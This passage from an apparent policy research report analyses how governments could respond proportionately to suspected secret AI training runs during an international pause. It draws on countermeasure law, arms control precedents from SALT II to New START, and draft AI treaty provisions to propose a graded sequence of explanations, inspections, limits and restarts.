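If A's countermeasure turns out to be a mistake, B may respond in a different field. It might lack the chips for a matched run but could withhold minerals it had promised to sell. The Commission deliberately allowed such responses, partly because an injured state may be unable to respond in kind. It added that a countermeasure in the same or a closely related field is more likely to be proportionate.

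Full resumption would be hard to justify as a response to one training run. It has no natural end, and would free A from the whole pause because of a violation that might have lasted six weeks. Covert sabotage that spoiled a training run without physical damage is a less clear case than bombing, because governments disagree about when a cyberattack amounts to force. Even if the sabotage fell short of force, A could hardly call on B to stop and then keep its response secret. A might also destroy work that B could not restore.

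### Whether a matched run can be undone

A matched run is reversible in the sense that A can stop training and obey the limit again the next day, but A keeps the model and what its researchers learned. The Commission accepts that some effects of a countermeasure will outlast it, but warns against creating situations that "cannot be rectified" whatever the other state does. A run that produced a significantly more capable model would come close to creating such a situation. A would also have to explain why a more easily reversible measure, such as withholding chips, would not have been effective.

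A could reduce the problem by acting in stages. The International Court of Justice objected to Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube but not to its preparations for the diversion. A might likewise reserve chips, assemble data and announce a starting date for its training run, which would give B time to open the suspected site. If the run began, A could stop it as soon as B complied, without finishing the model. If the pause forbade undeclared preparations, A would need to declare its preparations or defend them as a countermeasure. They would be easier to defend than the run because they don't produce a new model.

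If A had better algorithms, its run would also have to use less computing power than B's to be proportionate.

### Harm that has not happened yet

Article 51 requires a response to be proportionate to the injury suffered, but governments would worry about a secret training run mainly because of what it might lead to. The run may not have harmed anyone by the time they suspect it, so a response proportionate to the harm so far could be far too weak to prevent a breakout.

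In the repeated game, a proportionate response may be too weak to deter cheating. On Gan's payoffs, a quarter of secret development lowers the other side's payoff by 1.9, so a commensurate response would lower the cheater's by about the same amount. At 50% detection, the minimum response needed for deterrence, calculated earlier, is 86% of the injury, which leaves little room between a response that is too weak and one that is too strong. At 25% detection, the minimum would be 194% of the injury. The law does not allow a larger response to make up for cheating that escapes detection, because countermeasures are supposed to induce compliance, not to punish. The Commission says that they must be proportionate in every case, so the limit would apply even if only a larger response would work.

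Judge Vereshchetin raised a similar objection in his dissent in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). He thought judges who rejected Czechoslovakia's countermeasure should have named another way for it to assert its rights, and he could find no effective one.

The existing test leaves some room to consider future harm. Article 51 refers to the gravity of the breach, and the Air Services arbitrators looked beyond the money that Pan American had lost. They also described the aim of countermeasures as restoring equality between the parties, which suggests a better way to judge proportionality in an AI pause. If B's run brought it three months closer to a breakout, A could reasonably claim that delaying B by about three months, for example by withholding chips, was proportionate. Experts would disagree about the figure, but they would at least be estimating a change that had already occurred.

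Scaling the response to the worst outcome that A feared would be much riskier. Almost any breach of an AI pause could be a step towards catastrophe, so proportionality would no longer limit the response. A frightened government could justify full resumption after an alarm with a 17% chance of being true.

The Articles also allow a state to plead necessity in extreme danger, even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Under Article 25, breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. One ambiguous alarm would hardly prove such a peril, and a rival could reply that a renewed race endangered its own survival. When Hungary pleaded necessity in the Danube case, the judges said that even a valid plea would not have ended the treaty, and that Hungary would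 have had to comply again as soon as the danger passed.

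## How governments answered suspected arms control breaches

The law of countermeasures limits how a government may respond to a breach, but does not oblige it to respond. In his January 1961 article "After Detection, What?", the American strategist Fred Iklé complained that the arms control debate was mostly about catching violations. He wrote that a state expecting to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can discourage, get around or absorb the other side's reaction.

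Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, listed what might follow detection. World opinion might turn against the cheater, and the injured country might react politically, rebuild the forces it would have had without the agreement, or go further. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recounts why Iklé expected little from most of these responses. The world soon forgets a violation, and the injured government may value its long-term policies more than punishing one evasion. Restoring the old military balance leaves the cheater no worse off than if there had been no agreement. Iklé summed up the cheater's bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He wanted governments to show that they would go beyond restoration, by spending more on defence and risking a sharper arms race.

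The strength of Iklé's doubt about restoration depends on how much the cheater values the agreement. With Gan's payoffs, where the pause is worth 2.5 to a state, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it from cheating. If the pause were worth only 1.2, the chance would have to be 91%.

### The SALT II limits, 1982 to 1986

In 1982 Ronald Reagan said that the United States would not undercut two agreements on long-range nuclear weapons, the SALT I interim agreement and SALT II, as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The first had expired. The Senate had never ratified the second, so Reagan could abandon its limits without proving a breach. Either side could likewise abandon a political pledge to pause AI without proving a breach.

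By 1985 the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of several violations. One charge was that the SS-25 was a second new type of intercontinental missile, when SALT II allowed only one. Moscow called it an updated SS-13. Whether it counted as new depended partly on throw-weight, the load a missile can carry, which American analysts had to estimate from test flights and intercepted radio data. According to *Two Sticking Points of SALT*, the Soviet chief of staff replied that the analysts had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's, but the Soviet Union would not disclose the specifications that might have settled the matter.

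Reagan responded in stages. On 10 June 1985 he extended his policy but said that Soviet violations called for "appropriate and proportionate responses" (Reagan Library, 1985). He also had a missile submarine dismantled to give the Soviet government more time, but it accused him of gradually "crawling" out of the treaty (*Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*, Los Angeles Times).

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the Soviet Union had wasted the year. The United States would no longer plan its forces around the SALT limits, though it would stay within them for some months, until it fitted its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles. If Moscow took corrective steps before then, he would take them into account. He also promised that the United States would not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union (Reagan Library, 1986). A White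 House official said the new approach could be called "tit for tat" in plain language (Los Angeles Times, 1986). It was milder than that, because Reagan gave about six months' warning and capped his own response.

A B-52 bomber landed in Texas on 28 November and put the United States over SALT II's limit of 1,320 launchers and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *SALT Violation Will Hurt Talks, Kremlin Asserts* reported that a Soviet spokesman said his country had no need to hurry and that "nothing fatal" would happen to its security.

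The warning did not stop the SS-25 deployments, but the response didn't start a feud either, perhaps because it was so small. The United States had exceeded the limit by one bomber, and Reagan had said he expected no appreciable growth in the number of American weapons. Both governments also wanted a new treaty, and they signed one on intermediate-range missiles a year later.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983 to 1989

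Reagan's list of violations included a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, for which the evidence was much better. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was meant to stop either side from defending its whole territory against missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide a national defence. In July 1983 American intelligence found the Krasnoyarsk radar under construction. It had a building 270 feet tall, stood more than 700 km from the nearest border, and faced northeast across Soviet territory.

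The Soviet Union said that the radar would track objects in space. Almost nobody believed this, because a space-tracking radar would point upward and this one pointed at the horizon (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018, *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*). The United States called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984, a violation without qualification in 1985, and "a significant violation of a central element" of the treaty in 1988. Its demand that the Soviet Union dismantle the radar did not change.

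The threats behind that demand were less steady. In March 1987 the administration called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but nine months later it signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Iklé had predicted such restraint from a government with more important policies to protect. In August 1988 the United States again said that new nuclear agreements would be impossible while the radar stood. It also raised the possibility of declaring a material breach, which could have led to the end of the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. The Defense Department wanted the declaration and the State Department opposed it. Reagan never made it, and the United States stayed in the treaty. Koch and colleagues found no American response designed specifically for the radar, apart from years of diplomatic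 pressure.

Soviet officials knew that the charge was true. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty, according to a translation from the National Security Archive. Moscow still sought something in return. It offered to freeze construction if the United States froze work on radars in Greenland and Britain, then to remove the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

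Shevardnadze added that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, calls this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed a memo on how to bargain over the radar two years earlier. The Soviet government had thus denied a true charge for six years, and some of its officials knew it was true for at least the last three. An accuser can learn very little from a denial, since an innocent government would also deny the charge.

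The radar did violate the treaty, but the most alarming explanation for it was probably wrong. Some Pentagon officials thought the Soviets had chosen the site to help manage a nationwide missile defence. The CIA concluded in June 1986 that the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning, and that the Soviets had built it in a prohibited location to be near transport and save money. Former Soviet officials later gave much the same account, saying that a legal site in the far north stood on permafrost and that they had expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality. If the United States had ended the treaty in 1983, it might have done so over a decision to cut construction costs. A laboratory that exceeds a limit on AI training could likewise be cutting corners rather than planning a breakout.

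Koch and colleagues give most of the credit for the outcome to American firmness and the rest to Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and more control over his own military. But one could easily give Gorbachev more of the credit, because American firmness achieved nothing under the two leaders before him and took four years to work on him. The United States also had time to wait. Radars of this kind took five to seven years to build and could not be hidden from satellites, so there was little danger of a sudden advance. A government that suspected a hidden training run could not count on having that much time.

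The United States left the Soviet Union a way to save face. The U.S. State Department memo *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* suggested that the Soviets could dismantle the radar and "salvage some of their investment for other uses", while both governments issued a joint statement on the treaty. In 1992 the United States agreed in principle to let Russia turn what was left of the radar into a furniture factory.

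### The INF Treaty, 2014 to 2019

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. According to Russia Matters, the State Department repeated the finding in each of the next three years.

For more than three years Washington did not publicly name the missile, and outsiders struggled to judge the charge. One expert told The Moscow Times (2017) that the missile probably had a range of about 2,000 km and looked identical to the Kalibr, a cruise missile Russia could legally fire from ships. It also seemed to use the same type of mobile launcher as the Iskander, a shorter-range system the treaty allowed. The analyst Jeffrey Lewis warned that, if so, every Iskander launcher might count as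 a violation. In November 2018 the American intelligence chief, Dan Coats, described the evidence. He said that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, and had then tested it from a mobile launcher over shorter distances.

The American response became more severe over five years. It began with diplomatic talks, including two meetings of the treaty's commission in 2016 and 2017. In December 2017 the United States sanctioned two Russian companies and began research on a missile, which the treaty permitted as long as there were no flight tests. A year later it declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. In February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended the treaty too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty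 would have banned.

The suspicion was probably right. Russia always denied it and displayed the missile in January 2019, claiming a range of 480 km. But America's NATO allies accepted the finding, and in October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had used missiles of this type against his country. Another Ukrainian official said one had flown more than 1,200 km.

In this case, the graduated response gave both sides time but did not bring Russia back into compliance, and Russia used the time better. American officials said in 2017 that Russia had moved from testing the missile to deploying it. By then, full compliance would have required Russia to admit years of false statements and destroy weapons already in service. Probably neither government still wanted the treaty much, either. It did not bind China, which had built many missiles of this kind, and Donald Trump mentioned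 China when he announced in October 2018 that he intended to leave. The exit may therefore be better evidence of his view of the treaty than of the merits of graduated responses.

### New START, 2023 to 2026

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. In January 2023 the United States found that this refusal violated the treaty. The next month Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limit on warheads.

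Russia openly suspended its participation in New START, so the United States needed no secret evidence of a breach. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded with countermeasures. It withheld its twice-yearly data on its forces, and from June 2023 it stopped notifying Russia of changes in the status and location of its missiles and launchers. It also revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. It kept to the warhead limit and said it would reverse these steps if Russia complied again.

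Russia did not comply, but the dispute stayed contained. Both governments said they were observing the limits, and American officials thought that if Russia had exceeded them, it was only by a small number. But they could no longer be sure, because each side had cut off information that the other used to check its forces. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to replace it.

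Self-interest could explain much of this restraint, since Russia was paying for a war and the United States was partway through replacing its old missiles and submarines. Both governments dropped New START's inspections and data exchanges but kept its limits. Doing the same under an AI pause would be dangerous, because neither side could use satellite pictures to estimate how far the other's research had gone.

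### The Iran nuclear deal, 2018 to 2025

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal on 8 May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Trump objected to the deal's terms, including when its limits would expire. His exit was an all-or-nothing act, but it was not a response to a suspected breach of those limits.

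Iran waited a year and then answered in steps. In May 2019 it said it would reduce its compliance every 60 days unless the remaining parties protected its oil sales and banks from American sanctions. It exceeded the limits on its uranium stockpile and enrichment level in July, dropped the limits on centrifuge research in September, and resumed enrichment at the underground site of Fordow in November. In January 2020 it said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of its centrifuges. Each time it said it could reverse the step if it got the promised benefits.

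Iran never got the economic benefits it wanted, because Britain, France and Germany could not persuade their companies to defy American sanctions. Its steps away from the deal became much larger after the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in late 2020. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April, compared with the deal's limit of 3.67%. Iran could dilute or export the uranium but would keep what it had learned about advanced centrifuges. Its breakout time fell from about a year under the deal to one or two weeks by 2024, according to the American secretary of state.

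The deal also contained an all-or-nothing response, known as snapback. Any party could complain to the UN Security Council of a serious failure to comply. After 30 days, all earlier UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The drafters chose this procedure so that Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. They included no option to restore only some of the UN sanctions.

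Snapback was easy to trigger, but it was too severe for a small violation and could be used only once. The United States tried to use it in August 2020, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States had already left the deal. The three European governments had formally complained about Iran's steps in January 2020, yet they waited more than five years to use snapback. None of Iran's early steps seemed worth losing the whole deal over. The Europeans triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, a few weeks before it was due to expire and two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The sanctions returned a month later, and Russia and China declared the move void.

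Iran's gradual steps kept the deal formally in force and left room for talks, but the Europeans could not meet its demands because the sanctions were American. The threat of snapback did not stop a series of small violations, perhaps because Iran could see how reluctant the Europeans were to use it. A threat to end an AI pause entirely could likewise fail to deter a state that went slightly further over the limit each quarter.

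### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The closest precedent for a pause based on pledges began on 31 October 1958, when the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons as talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. There was no treaty or inspection. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November. President Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. Under grim trigger, the moratorium would have ended that week. Instead, the Soviet Union stopped too, and the three countries refrained from tests for almost three years.

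The parties left the limits vague, and from 1960 American scientists secretly carried out experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which their government did not regard as weapons tests. Some officials in Washington suspected the Soviet Union of secret testing. In August 1961 a panel of scientists told President Kennedy that secret Soviet tests were possible but that it had found no evidence of any.

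The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing openly rather than in secret, announcing its decision on 30 August 1961 and setting off the first bomb two days later. It had clearly prepared for months, and more than 50 explosions followed that autumn. The United States tested underground within about two weeks but needed almost eight months to begin a series of atmospheric tests. Kennedy said afterwards that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. Under an AI pause, a government might find it just as hard to keep a research team ready to restart.

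Eisenhower's patience in 1958 worked in that the testing stopped, though the Soviet Union may only have been finishing a planned series. His patience probably did not cause the moratorium to collapse in 1961. By then France, which was outside the moratorium, had begun testing, and there was a crisis over Berlin. The damage was also limited. No single test could give either side a decisive lead, and in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground.

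Suspicions about secret tests returned in the 2020s. In October 2025 Trump ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and soon said Russia and China were testing in secret. His energy secretary said the American tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on whether Russia should prepare for its own tests. In February 2026 the State Department accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion in June 2020 and of hiding others. China denied it, and the organisation that runs the global monitoring network said its data could not confirm the charge.

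These accusations concern very small explosions, which are hard to tell apart from permitted experiments or minor earthquakes. Iklé thought evidence of a violation must strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts describes how American evidence lost some credibility, for example after the Reagan administration failed to convince allies that Soviet-backed forces had used chemical and biological weapons in Asia. He adds that some governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. A state that answered an unproven test "on an equal basis" would be playing tit-for-tat in response to an accusation that its rival might know to be false.

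### How little the record can settle

| Response | Was the suspicion right? | Did the violation end? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the SALT II limits, 1986 | Disputed for the SS-25 | No |
| Pressure over Krasnoyarsk, 1983–89 | Yes | Yes, after six years |
| Talks, sanctions and exit from the INF Treaty, 2014–19 | Probably | No |
| Withholding New START data, 2023–26 | Yes | No, but the warhead limit roughly held |
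| Iran's steps after the American exit, 2019–21 | Yes, since the United States left openly | No |
| Keeping the test moratorium, November 1958 | Yes | Yes, for almost three years |

These cases are too few, and too shaped by selection effects, to show which response rule works best. The first five are graduated responses, and only one ended the violation. If such responses worked half the time, 19% of samples of five would still contain at most one success. If they worked only a tenth of the time, 41% of samples would still contain at least one.

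Koch and colleagues, who studied Krasnoyarsk alongside Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea, admit that their cases may be unrepresentative because all of them involve noncompliance. A government that was tempted to cheat but decided against it rarely leaves a record. Governments also choose their responses to fit the situation. The United States was patient about the Krasnoyarsk radar, which would take years to finish, so its success there may be due to the slow construction rather than the patience.

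The greatest weakness of this record as a guide to an AI pause is that nearly all of these alarms were true, so it offers much less evidence about false ones. Two examples of false alarms from the same sources are discouraging. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly because they believed it still had forbidden weapons. Searches after the invasion showed that Iraq had probably destroyed most of its undeclared weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years, so he looked guilty even where he had complied.

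The other false alarm began in 1985, when the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites. In 1987 a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, proposed letting Americans see the site. Hoffman found a staff report that argued against the idea because visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was. When Velikhov took American scientists there in 1989, they saw lasers about as powerful as those that Western factories could buy. An innocent state can thus have its own reasons to refuse an inspection, and a laboratory that had fallen far behind its rivals might have the same ones.

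The cases also do not strictly test response rules, because the governments mostly improvised their responses. Snapback is the only response that its drafters had fully specified in advance. Koch and colleagues recommend that governments decide before signing an agreement which violations are likely and how they would respond. They acknowledge that a government may not want it known that it is preparing for its partner to cheat, but they think that knowing about these preparations would deter the partner.

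## A graded sequence of responses for an AI pause

Governments that suspected a breach of an arms control agreement mostly improvised their response. Several proposals for AI agreements try to set at least part of the response in advance.

### What published proposals allow

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, requires a country that suspects another of a violation to notify it. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself (the Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten). If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the agreement's Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, for a challenge inspection. The suspect must then open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. If the council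 finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range up to military strikes on AI hardware.

The drafters hoped that such short deadlines would persuade countries to wait for a ruling before acting alone. But the council may be unable to rule. It acts by unanimous consensus, according to MIRI's *Summary*, so either country could presumably block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the draft on the If Anyone Builds It book website, has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. Neither country could then block an inspection alone, though the suspected country would still have a say in choosing the inspectors.

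A country can take a protective action without anyone's approval, but it needs credible evidence that another state is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures, such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons, its targets and its conditions for stopping, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. The council reviews the action only afterwards. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* also has the council report its findings to all the parties. On paper, the United States could therefore bomb a Chinese data centre without China's consent but could not inspect it. Drafters could fix this by letting an inspection go ahead unless the council voted to stop it, much as snapback worked in the Iran deal. MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would help prevent abuse.

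None of MIRI's response clauses lets the accuser resume its own AI development. This makes sense if superintelligence would probably kill everyone no matter who built it, as MIRI believes. A country can withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but during that time it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining parties may still attack it. These threats would probably work better against a small country than between two nuclear powers.

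Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes, more pessimistically, that no party can halt another's AI development and that countries comply mainly to protect their reputations. It recommends a five-year agreement, extendable by two years, that lets parties withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Four months is roughly the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could withdraw in time to stay ahead of an outsider that began to catch up. A government that suspected another member of a breach would probably try to use the clause too, although Finke did not design it for that. If leaving takes four months and a graduated response takes eight, an impatient government may leave before the response is complete. Drafters should therefore make the notice period at least as long as the sequence of responses.

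Other papers list milder measures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how inspectors with ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks, demand a temporary halt at some computing clusters, or impose partial penalties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that enforcement could include revoking the licences that chips need to run, making chips deactivate themselves, or restricting trade.

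### A worked sequence

The illustrative sequence below combines these measures. The percentages are the chances that the suspect is cheating after one, two and three independent alarms in the running example, which starts from a 2% prior. The durations are assumptions.

| Step | Evidence needed | Cost if the alarm is false | Time | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | One alarm (17%) | Some embarrassment | One week | A convincing answer, or a breach that the suspect reports and stops |
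| Urgent inspection | One unexplained alarm (17%) | Some exposed secrets | Three weeks | A clean inspection |
| Limits on the suspect alone | Two alarms (67%), or refusal of an inspection | Idle data centres | Three months | The suspect opens the sites and inspectors find nothing |
| Partial suspension | Three alarms (95%) | Both states develop AI at half speed | Three months | Ends automatically unless the accuser renews it |
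| Full restart | Still 95%, and the suspect has neither stopped nor opened its sites | The loss of the pause | One month to prepare | A new agreement |

The United States and China could request explanations through their planned incident channel, although War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the channel has no enforcement or verification mechanism. The week also gives a government time to discover and report a breach by one of its companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that cloud providers and host governments could reasonably be expected to notice violations on their territory before international inspectors do, and to report them.

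The inspection matters most because it can raise the estimated chance that the state is cheating from 17% to 67%, or lower it. If inspectors would find only half of all violations, a clean inspection lowers the chance to 10%, still five times the original 2%. If they would find 90%, it lowers the chance to about 2%. Inspectors following up an alarm based on electricity data could avoid repeating the alarm's error by examining the chips and the records of what ran on them.

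Limits on the suspect alone could follow a rule in MIRI's draft that owners must switch off any group of chips whose activity inspectors can't verify. Nobody would have to decide that the suspect has cheated. The accuser would also have less reason to invent a charge, because it would gain no licence to develop AI. The limits would slow a suspect that is cheating on declared chips, but would do nothing about hidden ones. On Gan's assumptions, switching off 44% of a secret programme's computing power would slow its research by a quarter. That would add 1.5 months to the time it needs to catch up if the limits applied from the start, and less if they came later.

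A partial suspension needs evidence as strong as a full restart does if restarting at half speed does half the harm when the suspect is innocent and half the good when it is guilty. The threshold stays at 79%, so two alarms aren't enough for either. The advantage of a partial suspension is that inspections continue and the pause returns by default. In a pause that used MIRI's limits, for example, both states could raise the ceiling on training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations for three months. A run of 10²⁵ operations would still take less computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-4, though modern methods would yield a better model.

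The next table shows the running example over 1,000 quarters, in 20 of which the state cheats. It treats each further check as equivalent to another alarm.

| Step reached | Quarters of compliance, independent errors | Quarters of compliance, shared errors | Quarters of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and inspection | 49 | 49 | 10 |
| Limits on the suspect | 2.5 | 20 | 5 |
| Partial suspension | 0.1 | 8 | 2.5 |

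If the checks' errors are independent, innocent states almost never face a suspension, but if one mistake can cause errors in several checks, suspensions of innocent states outnumber those of cheaters by about three to one. Each check also misses half of the remaining cheaters, though a state that keeps cheating will set off new alarms.

### Fitting the sequence into the response window

If monitors notice a secret programme two months after it starts and the five steps take eight months, the accuser restarts after ten months. This fits within the 12-month response window at the start of Gan's pause, but not the 8.6-month window a year later or the 5.7-month window a year after that. Two months is also optimistic. If monitors took four months to notice the programme, detection and the five steps together would take the whole 12 months.

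Some of the work can overlap. The accuser can request an explanation and an inspection on the same day, which saves a week. It can also prepare its restart during the earlier steps, which saves a month. Governments can agree on a list of acceptable inspectors before any dispute begins, reserve chips for a restart and keep a research team ready. The restart then comes after 8.75 months. If the partial suspension and the limits on the suspect also take one month each instead of three, the restart comes after 4.75 months.

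| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Steps one after another | Overlapping steps | Overlapping and shortened steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 months to spare | 3.3 to spare | 7.3 to spare |
| 12 | 8.6 | Too late by 1.4 | Too late by 0.1 | 3.9 to spare |
| 24 | 5.7 | Too late by 4.3 | Too late by 3.0 | 1.0 to spare |

The original sequence stops fitting after about seven months of the pause, and the overlapping version stops fitting after about eleven. Gan concludes that a longer agreement needs a response standard that changes with the date, an earlier scheduled restart, or other safeguards. For instance, drafters could allow three months for each of the middle steps during the first six months of the pause and one month each after that.

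Shorter steps leave less time to collect evidence. The next quarter's monitoring could produce a third alarm if the limits last three months, but with only one month, the accuser would probably have to inspect another site to get its third piece of evidence.

An accuser that is ahead may not need a full restart. In Gan's model, a leader that resumes before the follower catches up keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed, so half speed is more than enough. The leader only has to begin the partial suspension in time. In the overlapping version, the partial suspension begins after 5.75 months, which is soon enough one year into the pause but almost exactly when the window closes two years into it. A partial suspension would not work for a follower that caught the leader cheating, or against a cheater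 with as much computing power as the leader.

The scheduled end of the pause also limits what a cheater can gain. Gan's equations imply that a programme started in roughly the last four months of a 36-month pause would not catch up before the leader resumed development. A late alarm may therefore justify more patience than one in the middle of the pause.

A government can reasonably skip steps when the evidence is already strong enough for a later one. If joint inspectors find a training run in a hidden data centre, the government doesn't need three more months of limits to check whether the first alarm was true. Lack of time alone doesn't justify skipping to a restart, because it doesn't raise a 17% chance of cheating, and with the payoffs used here even 67% is too low for a restart. A government with two alarms and little time could go straight to limits on the suspect and inspect more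 sites while those limits are in force.

### Many small breaches

A state that knows what evidence leads to each response can try to stay just below the threshold. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied deterrence, described this tactic in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A child told to stay out of the water may put his feet in, then stand up, then wade a little further, without ever doing anything that clearly calls for punishment. Schelling argued that if nothing sharply separates a minor violation from a major one, an intruder can begin with something too small to provoke a response and increase it gradually. Iran's steps away from the nuclear deal had a similar effect, because none of the early ones seemed worth a snapback.

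A partial solution is to add up the violations. If a breach that gained three months of progress would lead to limits on the suspect, four proven breaches that gained three weeks each could lead to the same limits. As the Interim Accord case suggests, the accuser would have to complain about each breach at the time. The record should measure progress, because a count of chips would make small breaches look much less useful than they are.

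This does little about small breaches that monitors can barely detect. Suppose a modest secret programme sets off an alarm in 10% of quarters, compared with 5% for a compliant state. A rule that triggered a response after four or more alarms in five years would flag only 13% of such cheaters, and would wrongly flag 1.6% of compliant states. Lowering the threshold would flag more of both. Drafters may have to accept some undetected cheating on this scale and stop development early enough that such cheating would not be decisive.

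### Deterrence, bargaining and escalation

A graded sequence deters cheating less than grim trigger does, but it only has to make cheating unprofitable. A state that cheats for one quarter gains 0.7. If monitors and inspectors each catch half of all cheating, the state has a 25% chance of facing limits. To deter cheating, those limits must reduce its payoff by about 2.8, compared with 1.56 for a penalty that follows a single alarm. A state loses only 1.9 in a quarter when it pauses and its rival advances, so three months of limits might well be too mild.

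Better inspections would remove most of this weakness. If inspectors caught 90% of cheating after an alarm, the chance of facing limits would rise to 45%, and limits that lower the cheater's payoff by 1.56 would again be enough. Because an innocent state would rarely fail both tests, the pause would keep almost its full value of 2.5, before subtracting the cost of the inspections. The inspection also covers the same quarter as the alarm, so a state can't escape by cheating in one quarter and complying in the next, as it could under the double-alarm rule. But this works only if a training run leaves traces that inspectors can still find weeks later.

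Every step also gives the two governments something to bargain over. The accuser may say that an explanation was incomplete, or the suspect may argue about which rooms inspectors can enter. A cheater gains from each week of argument. The treaty could set a deadline for each step and specify what happens if it passes without agreement. For example, the limits would begin if the inspectors still couldn't get in, and the case would close if they got in and found nothing, even if the accuser was still suspicious. Disputes over whether a technology is dangerous, like the one over the Chinese company in Plan A's scenario, need a separate procedure because no inspection can settle them.

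Partial measures could still escalate. A state that thinks it is innocent may respond to a power-off order by demanding one against its accuser. The treaty could extend MIRI's proposed promise not to retaliate to these milder steps, so that a suspect could challenge a measure before joint inspectors but not respond with one of its own. A government might break that promise. But requests for explanations, inspections and limits involve no new AI development, so a dispute over them would damage relations without making AI more capable. The danger is much greater once a partial suspension begins, which is another reason to require strong evidence for it.

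Domestic pressure could push leaders to skip steps for bad reasons. If the first alarm leaks, the public may hear that the rival has cheated and not that the chance of cheating is only 17%. Under the sequence, a president could at least announce an inspection within days instead of appearing to do nothing. Automatic expiry would later allow a leader to let a suspension lapse without announcing a concession. But a leader could also use the sequence to escalate, by announcing each step so loudly that the next one seemed unavoidable. Keeping the request for an explanation confidential would reduce this risk, though if the request leaked, the secrecy might look like a cover-up.

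### A fixed line for the gravest acts

A treaty could combine the graded sequence with an immediate restart for a short list of extreme acts. Schelling argued that rivals find it easier to keep to a simple, distinct limit, such as using no poison gas, than to one that is a matter of degree, such as using only a little. A ban on removing the monitors from a large data centre is similarly clear, unlike a ban on "excessive" research.

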